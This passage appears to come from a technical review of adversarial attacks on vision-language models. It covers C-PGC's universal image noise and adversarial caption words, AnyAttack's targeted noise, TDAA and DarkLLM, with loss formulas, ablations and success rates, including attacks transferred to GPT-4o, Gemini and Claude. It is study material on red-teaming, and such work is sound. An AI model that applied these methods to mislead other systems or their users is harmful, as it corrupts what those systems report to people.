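When the victim's encoder had the same architecture as the attacker's, segmentation almost completely failed. SAN's score fell from 54.1 to 6.1 on a standard measure of overlap with the correct regions, where 100 is perfect. Attacking the shared features also worked far better than attacking another model's outputs. Perturbations designed to make SAN's segmentation fail lowered the score of a second model, DeOP, only from 48.7 to 37.2, while those targeting CLIP's features lowered it to 5.7.

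The attack hurt question answering least, with models keeping about two thirds of their clean accuracy on average. Hu and colleagues suggest that these models often guess from the wording of the question and so depend less on the image. But the models also used a different encoder from the attacker's, so the test can't separate the effect of the new task from that of the new encoder.

An attack that works on one kind of task may not work on another. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports that the tasks affected depend on which part of a transformer's attention layers is attacked. In *Bridging the Task Gap*, Liu and colleagues (2025) write that existing attacks on CLIP do not easily work on both fine-grained and coarser tasks, because the two require conflicting changes to the image. AdvCLIP's loss targets only the final embedding and has no term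 for the location of objects, so its results on retrieval and classification don't reliably predict how the patch would affect an object detector.

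## Changing the image and the caption together

Unlike AdvCLIP, the C-PGC attack by Fang and colleagues changes the caption as well as the image, and most of its tests are on victim models that were not used in training. It adds the same faint pattern to every image, changing each pixel by at most 12/255, and replaces one word in every caption with the same learned word.

The tests cover ALBEF, BLIP and two versions of CLIP, one with a transformer and one with a convolutional network as its image encoder. They also include TCL, which closely resembles ALBEF but trains with extra contrastive losses, and X-VLM, which learns to match phrases with parts of an image. In each test, the attacker uses one of the six models as the surrogate to create the perturbations, then tries them on all six.

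### A generator that receives captions

The image generator starts from a fixed 3 by 3 grid of random numbers, which its layers enlarge step by step to the size of an image. It has no discriminator. Some of its layers use cross-attention, the mechanism that mixes image features into the word vectors in ALBEF. In C-PGC it works the other way round and mixes caption features into the perturbation:

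$$Q=hW_q,\quad K=eW_k,\quad V=eW_v,\qquad \text{output}=\operatorname{softmax}\!\Big(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt d}\Big)V$$

Here $h$ holds the generator's intermediate values, $e$ is the caption embedding from the surrogate's text encoder, the three matrices $W$ are learned, and $d$ is the dimension of the vectors in $Q$ and $K$. The softmax turns the comparison of $Q$ with $K$ into weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of $V$.

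The mechanism is probably simpler than it looks in the formula. Each training image has several captions, and Fang and colleagues average the caption embeddings into a single vector. If the generator compares its values only with that vector, the softmax covers one item, whose weight is always 1. The layer then outputs a linear transformation of the averaged embedding, whatever $Q$ contains, so the generator receives a rough summary of the picture's content but can't pick out particular words.

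A universal perturbation has to be the same for every image, but this generator's output depends on the captions it receives. The pseudocode from Fang and colleagues resolves this by keeping only the last perturbation computed in training. Each training step samples an image, computes a perturbation from the fixed noise and that image's captions, and updates the generator. The final perturbation therefore depends on the last captions sampled. The attacker adds it to every test image and no longer needs the generator or any captions.

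This could only work if the captions have little influence on the pattern by the end of training. A perturbation tailored to one picture's captions would do poorly on thousands of other pictures, but C-PGC's perturbation does well on them. It is then unclear why the captions help. They may add variation that keeps the generator from settling on a poor pattern early, or the cross-attention layers may help only because they make the network larger. Fang and colleagues tested the generator without these layers, but a better control would keep them and feed them the same vector at every step.

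### The reversed contrastive loss

Like AdvCLIP, C-PGC trains its generator with a reversed contrastive loss, which pushes the altered image away from its true captions and pulls it toward false ones:

$$\mathcal{L}_{CL}=\log\frac{\sum_{i,j}e^{s(v'_i,\,t_j)/\tau}}{\sum_{i,j}e^{s(v'_i,\,t_j)/\tau}+\sum_{i,k}e^{s(v'_i,\,t^{\text{far}}_k)/\tau}}$$

The $v'_i$ are copies of the altered image, the $t_j$ are its own captions, and the $t^{\text{far}}_k$ are the captions used as false matches. As before, $s$ is the cosine similarity of the embeddings, and the temperature $\tau$ is 0.1.

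Suppose there is one copy of the image, one true caption with a similarity of 0.4 and one false caption with a similarity of −0.1. The fraction is 0.993, so the loss is about −0.007. If the attack lowers the true caption's similarity to 0.1 and raises the false one's to 0.2, the fraction falls to 0.269 and the loss to about −1.31. With one caption of each kind, the loss depends only on the gap between the two similarities, so lowering the true caption's similarity by 0.1 has the same effect as raising the false one's by 0.1.

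C-PGC differs from AdvCLIP mainly in how it chooses false captions. AdvCLIP's loss pulls a photograph of a beach most strongly toward captions it already resembles, such as one about a lake. C-PGC draws a random batch of caption sets from the training data and keeps only the set farthest from the clean image, perhaps one about a kitchen.

The copies $v'_i$ make the pattern less dependent on exact pixel positions. The program resizes the image to five scales, from 0.5 to 1.5 times its original size, and adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. If that figure refers to a pixel scale of 0 to 1, the noise is about ten times as strong as the perturbation. A pattern that still lowers the loss after these changes is more likely to survive in another model that processes images differently.

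A second loss ignores the captions and pushes the altered image away from the clean one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{Dis}=-\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\lVert f_I(v'_i)-f_I(v_j)\rVert_2$$

Here $f_I$ is the surrogate's image encoder, and the $v_j$ are five resized and noisy copies of the clean image. The total loss is $\mathcal{L}_{CL}+0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{Dis}$. With five copies on each side, the sum in $\mathcal{L}_{Dis}$ has 25 distances. If the embeddings have length 1, no distance exceeds 2, so the weighted term can't fall below −5. The small weight keeps this term at roughly the same scale as the contrastive loss.

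The caption has its own generator with the same design and mirrored losses. It is conditioned on the image's embedding and learns to push the altered caption away from its own image and toward the farthest image in a random batch. C-PGC trains the two perturbations separately, comparing the altered image with clean captions and the altered caption with clean images. The finished attack pairs an altered image with an altered caption, a combination that neither loss covers. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that C-PGC ignores this interaction and suggest that using it could strengthen the attack. In *Asymmetric Relational-Geometry Driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Vision-Language Models*, Ye, Li and colleagues attribute the weak transfer of universal attacks partly to losses that treat images and text alike, although the two have different roles in these models.

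### From a vector to a word

The caption generator outputs a vector, which the program then maps to a word in the vocabulary. The vector has to be as long as those inside the surrogate's text encoder, so the noise input has three numbers for most of the models and two for CLIP, whose text encoder uses shorter vectors. Training has to use the continuous vector because choosing from a list of words has no useful gradient. The chosen word may therefore be a weaker attack than the vector. An attacker could avoid this by changing the victim's word embeddings directly, but that requires white-box access.

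To decide which word to replace, the program hides each word of the caption in turn and measures how far the caption's embedding moves:

$$i^{*}=\arg\max_i\; d\big(f_T(t),\,f_T(t_{\setminus i})\big)$$

Here $f_T$ is the text encoder and $t_{\setminus i}$ is the caption with word $i$ masked. The attack puts the learned word in place of the word whose masking changes the embedding most. The learned word is universal, but its position depends on the caption. A ten-word caption requires eleven passes through a text encoder, so the attacker has to keep the surrogate model, or at least its text encoder, after training.

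Fang and colleagues show three of the learned words. In image retrieval, "luckily" replaces "safely" in a caption about a mountain climber and replaces "currently" in one about a bowling alley. In a task that involves locating a described object, "object" replaces "guy" in "guy with hat". In a test of whether a sentence follows from a picture, "getting" replaces "selling" in "selling toys".

A replaced word can be easy to notice. An early version of the C-PGC paper gives the example "A getting is unmade with pillows on it", where the learned word "getting" replaced "bed", and acknowledges that it might attract attention. The final version emphasises a comparison using BERTScore, which rates how similar two texts are in meaning by comparing their word embeddings. With ALBEF as the surrogate model, C-PGC's captions score 0.875 against the originals. Captions from Co-Attack and SGA, which choose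 a new word for each caption, score 0.846 and 0.852. BERTScore doesn't test grammar, so a sentence with one absurd word can still score well.

Zhang, Bai and Huang (2026), in *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, rank words by their influence within a sentence and across sentences, and use the most influential ones as universal replacements.

### Retrieval on Flickr30K

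Fang and colleagues trained the generators for 40 passes over 30,000 captioned images and tested the result on separate images. Their main baseline is GAP, the 2017 image generator, with its classification loss replaced by one that pushes the altered image away from its captions. The table gives attack success rates for text retrieval and then image retrieval, with ALBEF as the surrogate. As before, the rate is the share of correct matches that become wrong, counted at R@1 or R@10.

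| Victim model | GAP, R@1 | C-PGC, R@1 | C-PGC, R@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF (the surrogate) | 69.78% / 81.59% | 90.13% / 88.82% | 80.50% / 75.17% |
| TCL | 22.15% / 29.97% | 62.11% / 64.48% | 34.80% / 34.28% |
| X-VLM | 6.61% / 18.37% | 20.53% / 39.38% | 4.20% / 11.72% |
| CLIP, transformer | 23.40% / 37.54% | 43.10% / 65.93% | 9.83% / 31.14% |
| CLIP, convolutional | 29.92% / 44.29% | 54.40% / 72.51% | 16.87% / 39.40% |
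| BLIP | 16.09% / 28.12% | 44.79% / 56.36% | 18.76% / 27.08% |

C-PGC beats GAP on every model, but many of its successful attacks only move the correct match slightly down the ranking. On the transformer version of CLIP, it breaks 43% of correct text matches at R@1 but only 10% at R@10, so the correct caption usually stays in the top ten. X-VLM is the most robust, losing only about 4% of its top-ten text matches.

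The attack harms image retrieval more in both versions of CLIP than in TCL, although TCL is much closer to ALBEF in design. GAP shows the same pattern. CLIP's correct matches may have narrower margins, so even a poorly aimed change could break them.

The choice of surrogate also matters. These are averages over both retrieval directions:

| Surrogate | GAP on the surrogate | C-PGC on the surrogate | GAP on the other five | C-PGC on the other five |
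|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | 75.7% | 89.5% | 25.6% | 52.4% |
| TCL | 81.5% | 92.8% | 28.8% | 48.1% |
| X-VLM | 88.1% | 92.6% | 28.7% | 47.8% |
| CLIP, transformer | 88.1% | 91.0% | 25.7% | 39.4% |
| CLIP, convolutional | 77.4% | 95.4% | 23.5% | 37.3% |
| BLIP | 60.3% | 77.3% | 22.9% | 42.8% |

An attack's success on the surrogate does not predict how well it transfers to other models. Perturbations trained on the convolutional version of CLIP have the highest success rate on their own surrogate and the lowest on other models. Perturbations trained on either version of CLIP succeed only about a third of the time on models other than CLIP.

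Fang and colleagues also measured how much the attack increases the average distance between an image and its caption, using 5,000 pairs. With ALBEF as surrogate, the distance grows by 8.8% on ALBEF, 15.0% on TCL, 6.1% on X-VLM and 3.9% on the convolutional version of CLIP. They take this as evidence that C-PGC destroys the alignment between images and text. But the order of these figures doesn't match the success rates. The distance grows most on TCL, yet the attack succeeds more often on ALBEF. It also grows more on X-VLM than on CLIP, although the attack succeeds much less often on X-VLM. Retrieval depends on whether a wrong candidate ranks above the right one, which average distance doesn't measure.

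### How much the word contributes

Fang and colleagues' two baselines, GAP and ETU, change only the image. ETU is a universal attack that doesn't use a generator. C-PGC's lead over them therefore reflects both a different image perturbation and an added change to the caption. An early version of the paper separates these effects by running C-PGC with ALBEF as surrogate and leaving the captions unchanged. The table averages text and image retrieval on Flickr30K.

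| Attack | ALBEF | TCL | BLIP | X-VLM and both CLIPs | All five other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAP | 75.7% | 26.1% | 22.1% | 26.7% | 25.6% |
| ETU | 81.3% | 32.9% | 27.4% | 30.1% | 30.1% |
| C-PGC, image only | 86.5% | 50.2% | 34.2% | 30.0% | 34.8% |
| C-PGC, image and word | 89.5% | 63.3% | 50.6% | 49.3% | 52.4% |

Most of C-PGC's lead on models other than the surrogate comes from its adversarial word. The full attack beats ETU by an average of 22.2 points, of which the image perturbation accounts for 4.7 and the word for 17.5. Its lead over GAP is 26.7 points, of which the image perturbation accounts for 9.2. C-PGC's image perturbation clearly beats ETU's on TCL and BLIP, but does no better on X-VLM and the two versions of CLIP. On ALBEF, the surrogate, the word adds only three points because the image perturbation already breaks most matches.

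Fang and colleagues don't report the effect of the replaced word alone, but another of their experiments gives a rough idea. They removed the distance loss and replaced the contrastive loss with one that only maximises the squared distance between an image and its captions. The attack then broke just 12.0% of text matches on ALBEF, so the image perturbation had evidently failed. On the five other models, the average success rate was 33.9%, close to the 34.8% from C-PGC's full-strength image perturbation alone. Most of that damage probably came from the replaced word.

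The learned word may work by pushing the caption's embedding in a harmful direction, or mainly by displacing the caption's most informative word. For example, two captions that differ only in one key word become identical if "luckily" replaces it in both. Replacing the same word with a random one, or deleting it, would help distinguish these explanations. Without such a control, it is unclear how much the caption generator adds to the simple procedure that chooses which word to remove.

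The extra word also requires a stronger attacker. For text retrieval, the attacker must alter the captions in the searched collection, which someone who supplies both pictures and captions to a website could do. For image retrieval, the attacker would have to alter other users' search phrases.

Letting the attack replace more words makes it stronger still. In an early version of the paper, replacing a second word raised the attack's success rate on text retrieval by an average of 15 points across the five other models. Loosening the image limit helps less. The attack is much weaker when each pixel can change by only 4/255, but raising the limit from 12/255 to 16/255 strengthens it only slightly.

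### Which parts of the training matter

Fang and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the method one at a time, with ALBEF as the surrogate model and Flickr30K as the dataset. Every version in the table keeps the word change, and the rates are averages over both retrieval directions.

| Version | ALBEF | Five other models |
|---|---|---|
| Full C-PGC | 89.5% | 52.4% |
| No contrastive loss | 77.0% | 42.2% |
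| No distance loss | 81.0% | 50.3% |
| Random captions as false matches | 63.5% | 47.4% |
| No cross-attention | 84.1% | 41.7% |
| Squared distance from true captions replaces contrastive loss | 82.4% | 47.0% |
| Cosine distance from true captions replaces contrastive loss | 69.0% | 45.7% |

The contrastive loss matters more than the distance loss, especially for transfer. With the distance loss kept in all cases, it also beats two simpler losses that push the image away from its own captions without pulling it toward others. Its lead over the better of the two is about 7 points on ALBEF and 5 on the other models. Pulling the image toward false captions seems to help, although the contrastive loss also has a different mathematical form.

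The benefit of the contrastive loss depends on which captions it uses. With random false captions, success on ALBEF falls by 26 points, to well below the version without contrastive loss, possibly because random captions pull each image in a different direction and a single shared pattern can't match them all. The farthest captions may be more alike from image to image, which would give the pattern a consistent direction, but Fang and colleagues don't report how often the same captions are chosen. On other models, random captions still do better than no contrastive loss.

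Removing cross-attention lowers the attack's success rate by 5 points on ALBEF and by an average of nearly 11 on the other models. One number behind the second figure looks wrong. Without cross-attention, the attack's success rate on the convolutional version of CLIP is listed as 40.64% for image retrieval and 47.15% for text retrieval. In every other version of the attack, the rate on this model is at least 15 points higher for image retrieval than for text retrieval. Without that entry, the average drop on the other models is about 8 points. Cross-attention still appears to help, but for the reasons given above, this doesn't prove that the content of the captions is responsible.

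The supplement also compares the contrastive loss with the simpler losses when none of them is combined with the distance loss, but these figures are unusable. The row for the contrastive loss mixes numbers from two versions in the main ablation, one with that loss and one without it. The comparison in the table, which includes the distance loss, doesn't have this problem.

### Captioning and locating objects

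Image captioning is a cleaner test of C-PGC's image perturbation because the model receives no text that the attacker could change. Fang and colleagues attacked BLIP and scored its captions with CIDEr, which measures agreement with human-written captions and gives more weight to distinctive words. Without an attack, BLIP scores 133.3. A perturbation trained on BLIP lowers this to 62.5, one trained on TCL to 88.9, and one trained on ALBEF to 92.5.

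The perturbation therefore carries over from matching to captioning. It also transfers to a different model, BLIP, but lowers that model's score by only about a third. The comparison has no baseline attack, so we can't tell whether C-PGC's losses suit captioning better than GAP's would.

In visual grounding, the model has to find the part of an image that a phrase describes. The attack changes both the image and the phrase. On the validation images of RefCOCO+, a standard dataset for this task, accuracy falls as follows:

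| Victim model | No attack | Trained on ALBEF | Trained on TCL | Trained on X-VLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | 58.4% | 37.1% | 42.2% | 37.6% |
| TCL | 59.6% | 43.6% | 39.0% | 39.5% |
| X-VLM | 70.8% | 51.8% | 52.7% | 33.1% |

Perturbations trained on X-VLM harm ALBEF almost as much as those trained on ALBEF itself, but in text retrieval on Flickr30K, the same change of surrogate reduces the success rate from 90.1% to 24.5%. The changed word likely explains the difference. The phrases are short, and many of the published examples lose the noun that identifies the target, as when "dark colored lamb" becomes "dark colored object". Any model would have trouble with such a phrase, and a person might too.

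The same problem affects visual entailment, where a model decides whether a sentence follows from a picture, contradicts it or does neither. C-PGC lowers accuracy by nearly 20 points on average. But if a picture shows a vendor selling toys, the altered sentence "A street vendor is getting toys" may no longer follow from it, and a model that changes its answer could be right. Counting every answer that differs from the original label as a success therefore overstates the attack's effect. Fang and colleagues present these results only for reference, because other researchers have found many labelling errors in the dataset.

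### Swapping the training data

An attacker may not have images like the victim's. To test this, Fang and colleagues trained perturbations on Flickr30K and used them on MSCOCO, a larger collection of captioned photographs, then did the reverse. They conclude that the difference between the datasets weakens the attack. Averaged over all surrogates, victims and retrieval directions, however, the effect is very small:

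| Test data | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Flickr30K | 52.1% | 50.9% |
| MSCOCO | 66.6% | 66.9% |

With ALBEF as surrogate, training on Flickr30K even improves transfer to other models by about five points on both test sets. The choice of surrogate data seems to matter less than it did for AdvCLIP, where a patch trained on one dataset could do twice as much damage as one trained on another. But Flickr30K and MSCOCO both consist of everyday photographs with short, literal captions, so swapping them doesn't test how the perturbation would work on medical scans or product pictures.

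MSCOCO's test collection has five times as many images, so each correct match has more competitors and loses first place more easily. The higher rates on MSCOCO therefore don't mean that the perturbation is stronger there. Fang and colleagues describe C-PGC as raising the success rate of attacks transferred from ALBEF to TCL on MSCOCO by 82.49% for text retrieval and 76.24% for image retrieval, but these figures are the success rates themselves. The gains over GAP are 28.9 and 30.8 points, respectively.

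All twelve of GAP's success rates on MSCOCO with the surrogates BLIP and the convolutional version of CLIP are identical to those on Flickr30K, and were almost certainly copied by mistake. They make GAP look weaker than it probably is, since its success rates with the other four surrogates are mostly higher on MSCOCO than on Flickr30K.

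## Steering a model toward a chosen output

AdvCLIP and C-PGC are untargeted attacks. A targeted attacker might want a chatbot to describe a photograph of a beach as a street protest.

### Why a particular mistake is harder

Suppose an attack scrambles an image's embedding so thoroughly that the model ranks 1,000 captions in random order. The true caption and the attacker's chosen caption then each come first in about one search out of a thousand. The attack therefore succeeds 99.9% of the time as an untargeted attack, but only 0.1% of the time as a targeted one.

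A targeted attack has to move the embedding to a particular place. If the victim isn't the surrogate model used to create the attack, the same pixel changes also have to move the victim's embedding to the corresponding place, and they often don't. Fang, Kong and colleagues tested this on image classifiers in *CLIP-Guided Generative Networks for Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2024), with eight target classes and a limit of 16/255 per pixel. The best attack that optimises each image separately made its surrogate, ResNet-152, choose the target class for 95.1% of images, but it succeeded only 12.8% of the time on average on six other classifiers. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the two figures were 99.6% and 4.3%.

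Targeted attacks transfer better to other models when a trained generator produces the perturbation. CGNC, which comes from largely the same team as C-PGC, trains one generator for many target classes. The generator receives the image and CLIP's text embedding of a phrase such as "a photo of a sea lion", and training lowers the surrogate classifier's cross-entropy loss for the target class. An earlier generator, C-GSP, received the image and only a vector of zeros with a 1 in the target class's position. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, C-GSP reached an average success rate of 40.5% on the six other classifiers, and CGNC reached 58.4%.

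Fang and colleagues attribute this lead to the knowledge in CLIP's text embeddings, but in their ablation the embeddings alone produced only a small part of the gain. Without cross-attention, replacing the class markers with CLIP embeddings raised the average success rate on four other classifiers from 57.4% to 59.2%. Adding cross-attention raised it to 65.4%. They didn't test cross-attention with the plain class markers, so much of the gain may come from the extra layers.

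CGNC can target only classes that its surrogate classifier recognises, and it was tested only against classifiers. An attacker who wants a chatbot to describe an arbitrary scene needs a training loss that doesn't depend on a list of classes.

### How AnyAttack turns a photograph into noise

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *AnyAttack*, let the attacker specify the target with a photograph. A frozen CLIP image encoder $E$ embeds the target photo $x$, and a trained decoder $F$ turns the embedding into noise $\delta$. The attacker adds the noise to an unrelated photo $x_r$, which should then look like the target to the encoder:

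$$\delta=F(E(x)),\qquad E(x_r+\delta)\approx E(x)$$

The decoder is a perturbation generator without a discriminator. Its input doesn't include the photo that will carry the noise, so the attacker can add the same noise to any photo. The noise can change each pixel by at most 16/255, compared with 12/255 in C-PGC.

Training needs no captions or labels, because the target's own embedding is the goal. Zhang and colleagues could therefore pre-train the decoder on just the images from LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images. The encoder was CLIP's ViT-B/32, whose embeddings have 512 numbers.

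The program shuffles the photos within each batch before adding the noise, so it might add noise made from a picture of a dog to a picture of a bridge. If it added each noise pattern to the photo it came from, the decoder could succeed by outputting nothing. The program uses five different orders, so each pattern has to work on five photos, although the decoder computes it only once.

The altered photos go back through the encoder. Let $z_i$ be the embedding of target $i$ and $z_i^{adv}$ the embedding of the photo that carries its noise, both scaled to length 1. The pre-training loss for a batch of $n$ targets is

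$$\mathcal{L}_{Pre}=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_i^{adv}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp(z_i\cdot z_j^{adv}/\tau)}$$

AnyAttack uses CLIP's own contrastive loss to pull an altered photo toward its target, with the other altered photos in the batch serving as wrong answers. AdvCLIP reverses the sign of this loss.

The temperature $\tau$ falls from 1 to 0.07 over the first 10,000 steps. Suppose the batch has 600 targets and the decoder is already perfect, giving a similarity of 1 for each correct pair and 0 for all others. At a temperature of 1, the correct pair gets a probability of only 0.45%, and the loss pushes almost equally against all 599 wrong targets. At 0.07, the correct pair gets 99.96%, and any remaining push is mostly against the wrong targets with the highest similarity. Training thus starts with broad differences between pictures and moves on to fine ones.

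Pre-training took 520,000 steps on three graphics cards, each handling 600 images per step, for a total of about 936 million target images. If each target had five carriers, the encoder processed nearly 4.7 billion altered photos, several hundred times as many as in the training of Hayes and Danezis's 2017 generator. After this training, the attacker can aim for a new target by running the encoder and the decoder once.

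### Fine-tuning and extra surrogates

Zhang and colleagues then fine-tune the decoder for 20 passes over a smaller dataset, taking the carrier photos from another collection. They use one of two losses. The bidirectional loss, intended for retrieval, averages the contrastive loss over both directions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{Bi}=-\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\log\frac{e^{z_i\cdot z_i^{adv}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_i\cdot z_j^{adv}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{z_i\cdot z_i^{adv}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_i^{adv}\cdot z_j/\tau}}\right)$$

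The cosine loss, intended for captioning and classification, raises the similarity between each altered photo and its own target but doesn't penalize similarity to other targets. The added term compares each altered photo with all the targets in the batch, so it also pushes a photo aimed at a black dog away from a target showing a brown dog.

Fine-tuning can also add two surrogate models, both vision transformers trained on ImageNet. The altered photo then has to match its target in both of these models as well as in the CLIP encoder, which discourages noise that exploits a quirk of that encoder.

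### AnyAttack's results on open models

For retrieval, Zhang and colleagues used 1,000 target images from MSCOCO and 1,000 carrier photos from ImageNet. They measured attack success as the recall between the altered photos and the captions of the target images, so an attack succeeds only if the model matches the photo to the chosen content. The table shows the average of R@1, R@5 and R@10 over both retrieval directions, and the AnyAttack results use the bidirectional loss.

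| Victim version of CLIP | Best earlier attack | AnyAttack without auxiliaries | AnyAttack with auxiliaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 20.9% | 26.2% | 35.9% |
| ViT-L/14 | 15.2% | 17.3% | 33.7% |
| ViT-L/14 with larger images | 14.6% | 15.2% | 33.2% |

On the two larger encoders, nearly all of AnyAttack's lead comes from the auxiliary surrogates. Two of the earlier methods, SU and AttackVLM, used only CLIP's ViT-B/32 as a surrogate, so the comparison doesn't show how they would do with the three networks AnyAttack used.

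The averages also don't show how rarely the chosen caption ranks first. With auxiliaries, R@1 is between 12.0% and 14.8% for caption retrieval and between 14.8% and 17.6% for image retrieval. The results table omits recall for the unaltered target photos, which would be the natural ceiling.

On SNLI-VE, a visual entailment dataset, an attack succeeds when the model gives the altered photo the answer that is correct for the target photo and its sentence. AnyAttack succeeds on 44.8% of pairs with auxiliaries, but only 17.5% without them. The best earlier attack, SASD-WS, which Zhang and colleagues adapted from image classification, succeeds on 24.8%.

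Captioning follows the same pattern. The table gives CIDEr scores, which here measure how closely the victim model's caption for the altered photo matches human captions for the target.

| Victim model | Best earlier attack | AnyAttack without auxiliaries | AnyAttack with auxiliaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 11.8 | 7.0 | 20.3 |
| BLIP-2 | 9.5 | 5.6 | 13.3 |
| BLIP | 12.4 | 6.1 | 13.0 |
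| MiniGPT-4 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 5.3 |

The full version leads on 22 of the 24 captioning measures, ties on one and trails on one, although Zhang and colleagues write that it is better on all of them.

All these scores are low. For comparison, BLIP scored 133.3 on unaltered photos in C-PGC's captioning test. That test used different images, but a score of 13.0 still means that most captions do not describe the target well. AttackVLM's scores of 1.5 to 3.6 are probably close to what unrelated captions get by chance, so AnyAttack does move the captions toward the target, but not very far.

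The ablation chart shows that a decoder trained from scratch on MSCOCO does much worse than one that starts from the LAION weights, which supports the compute-heavy pre-training.

### AnyAttack on commercial chatbots

Zhang and colleagues say AnyAttack transfers "seamlessly" to Google Gemini, OpenAI's GPT, Claude Sonnet and Microsoft Copilot. They measured success rates on Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, using 100 target images, but show only examples for Claude and Copilot.

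In a multiple-choice test, the chatbot received the altered photo and a text for the target, then rated the text as highly relevant, partially relevant or not relevant to the image. Zhang and colleagues counted both "highly" and "partially" as success. AnyAttack reached 31% on Gemini and 38% on GPT, compared with 5% and 28% for the best earlier attack. AttackVLM scored between 0% and 2%, so the chatbots rarely call an unrelated text relevant, and AnyAttack's rates must reflect a real effect of the noise. With 100 images, though, the ten-point lead on GPT could partly be chance.

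Recognising a text as partly relevant is also much easier than producing it. A chatbot might detect a vague furry shape in the noise and accept a caption about a dog, but not mention a dog when asked what is in the picture.

*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025), which introduced a competing attack called M-Attack, includes a stricter test of AnyAttack. It gives an overall success rate and also the share of answers that contain at least a quarter, at least half or all of the target's keywords. These are the results at AnyAttack's usual limit of 16/255:

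| Victim model | Success rate | A quarter of the keywords | Half | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42% | 44% | 20% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 48% | 46% | 21% | 5% |
| Claude 3.5 | 23% | 25% | 13% | 1% |

The overall rates are similar to those of Zhang and colleagues, which is good evidence that the attack transfers to closed models. But the overall rate closely tracks the loosest keyword test, and only a tenth or less of the successes on GPT-4o and Gemini would pass the strictest one. The attack also depends heavily on its large perturbation budget. The success rate on GPT-4o falls from 42% to 13% at 8/255 and to 5% at 4/255.

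### Matching a threat image

The attack in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, or TDAA, gives up AnyAttack's flexibility for reliability. The attacker picks one "threat image" $x_t$ and trains a generator $G$ for that image alone. The generator sees each photo before altering it, so every photo gets its own perturbation. With the victim's encoder $E$ frozen, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=2\,\lVert E(x+G(x))-E(x_t)\rVert_2+\lVert G(x)\rVert_2$$

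Minimising the first term gives the altered photo nearly the same embedding as the threat image, and minimising the second keeps the change small. Any network that uses only this embedding produces the same output for two images that share it, so a classifier gives them the same label even though the attacker knows nothing about its classes. The attacker can't specify a label directly but can choose a threat image that the classifier will probably label as desired.

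The main tests used ten encoders with the small ResNet18 architecture, all trained on CIFAR-10 without captions, and the attacker had the same encoder as the victim. An attack succeeds if the victim gives the altered photo the same label it gives the threat image. For most pairs of attacker and victim datasets, the success rate averaged over the ten encoders was above 93%. The lowest average was 60.8%, when the attacker used CIFAR-10 and the victim used ANIMALS10. The lowest rate on a single encoder for that pair was 21.2%. All the datasets have ten classes, so about a tenth of the photos would have had the target label without any attack.

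TDAA's success rates were between 67.7% and 100% with CLIP's ViT-B/32 as the encoder. Its generator averaged 84.3% to 100% against encoders that the victim had fine-tuned. These rates are much higher than AnyAttack's, but TDAA's attacker starts with the victim's own encoder and only has to steer the model to the chosen label out of ten.

Transfer to other encoders varied widely. A generator trained against the SwAV encoder succeeded on 93.3% of images with one other encoder and 3.6% with another. All of these encoders had the same architecture and training images, so the test doesn't cover transfer to a different kind of model.

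The choice of loss matters more in targeted attacks than in untargeted ones. When a contrastive loss replaced the Euclidean distance in TDAA, the success rate fell to about 10%, the level of chance. A contrastive loss needs wrong answers to compare with the right one, and TDAA has none because every photo has the same target. AnyAttack has a different target for each noise pattern in the batch, so the other targets can serve as wrong answers.

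The TDAA paper also compares the generator with a single noise pattern that is optimised directly and shared by all images. Averaged over seven encoders, the shared noise succeeded on 34.9%, 76.1% and 9.1% of images in three datasets, while the generator reached almost 100% on all three. This supports fitting the perturbation to each image, but it doesn't show that a generator finds better perturbations than direct optimisation, because the test didn't include perturbations optimised directly for each image.

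It is hard to judge how visible the changes are, because the paper sets a limit $\epsilon$ on the perturbation but doesn't give its value. It does report that the changes become noticeable when the weight on the embedding term is 5 instead of 2.

### DarkLLM: an instruction in place of a target photo

*DarkLLM* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets the attacker describe the target in words, such as an instruction to make a model see "a pair of stuffed bears". A small language model responds to the instruction with a sentence that contains a special token reserved for targeted attacks. A two-layer network then converts the language model's internal vector at that token into an attack embedding, which conditions the perturbation generator.

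The generator resembles C-PGC's but uses the attack embedding in place of the averaged caption embedding. The noise it generates for an instruction doesn't depend on the carrier image, so the attacker can add the same noise to any image.

Training uses captioned photos from MSCOCO as targets. The instruction contains the caption, and the loss compares the altered photo with the target photo itself:

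$$\mathcal{L}_{target}=1-\cos\big(E(x+\delta),\,E(x_t)\big)$$

The language model learns to turn a caption into an embedding that the generator can use to imitate the matching photo. The surrogate models are two versions of CLIP.

DarkLLM has separate tokens and generators for untargeted attacks, for attacks on segmentation and for a combination of them. When Sun and colleagues trained everything together, the untargeted attack improved much faster and weakened the targeted one. They therefore train the targeted generator first and freeze it before adding the others.

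In the targeted test, each victim model captioned the altered photo and the target photo. A language model then rated the similarity of the two captions from 0 to 1, and any rating above 0.3 counted as success. The test used 100 images and a perturbation limit of 16/255. Sun and colleagues tried four public versions of AnyAttack, and the table includes the strongest, which used MSCOCO and the bidirectional loss. DarkLLM's language model has one billion parameters in one column and two billion in the other.

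| Victim model | AnyAttack | DarkLLM, 1B | DarkLLM, 2B | Average similarity, 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 56.0% | 49.5% | 64.7% | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o | 60.0% | 64.6% | 67.7% | 0.28 |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.0% | 67.6% | 64.6% | 0.27 |
| GPT-5-mini | 53.0% | 54.5% | 58.6% | 0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.0% | 57.5% | 63.6% | 0.25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 46.0% | 52.5% | 60.6% | 0.23 |

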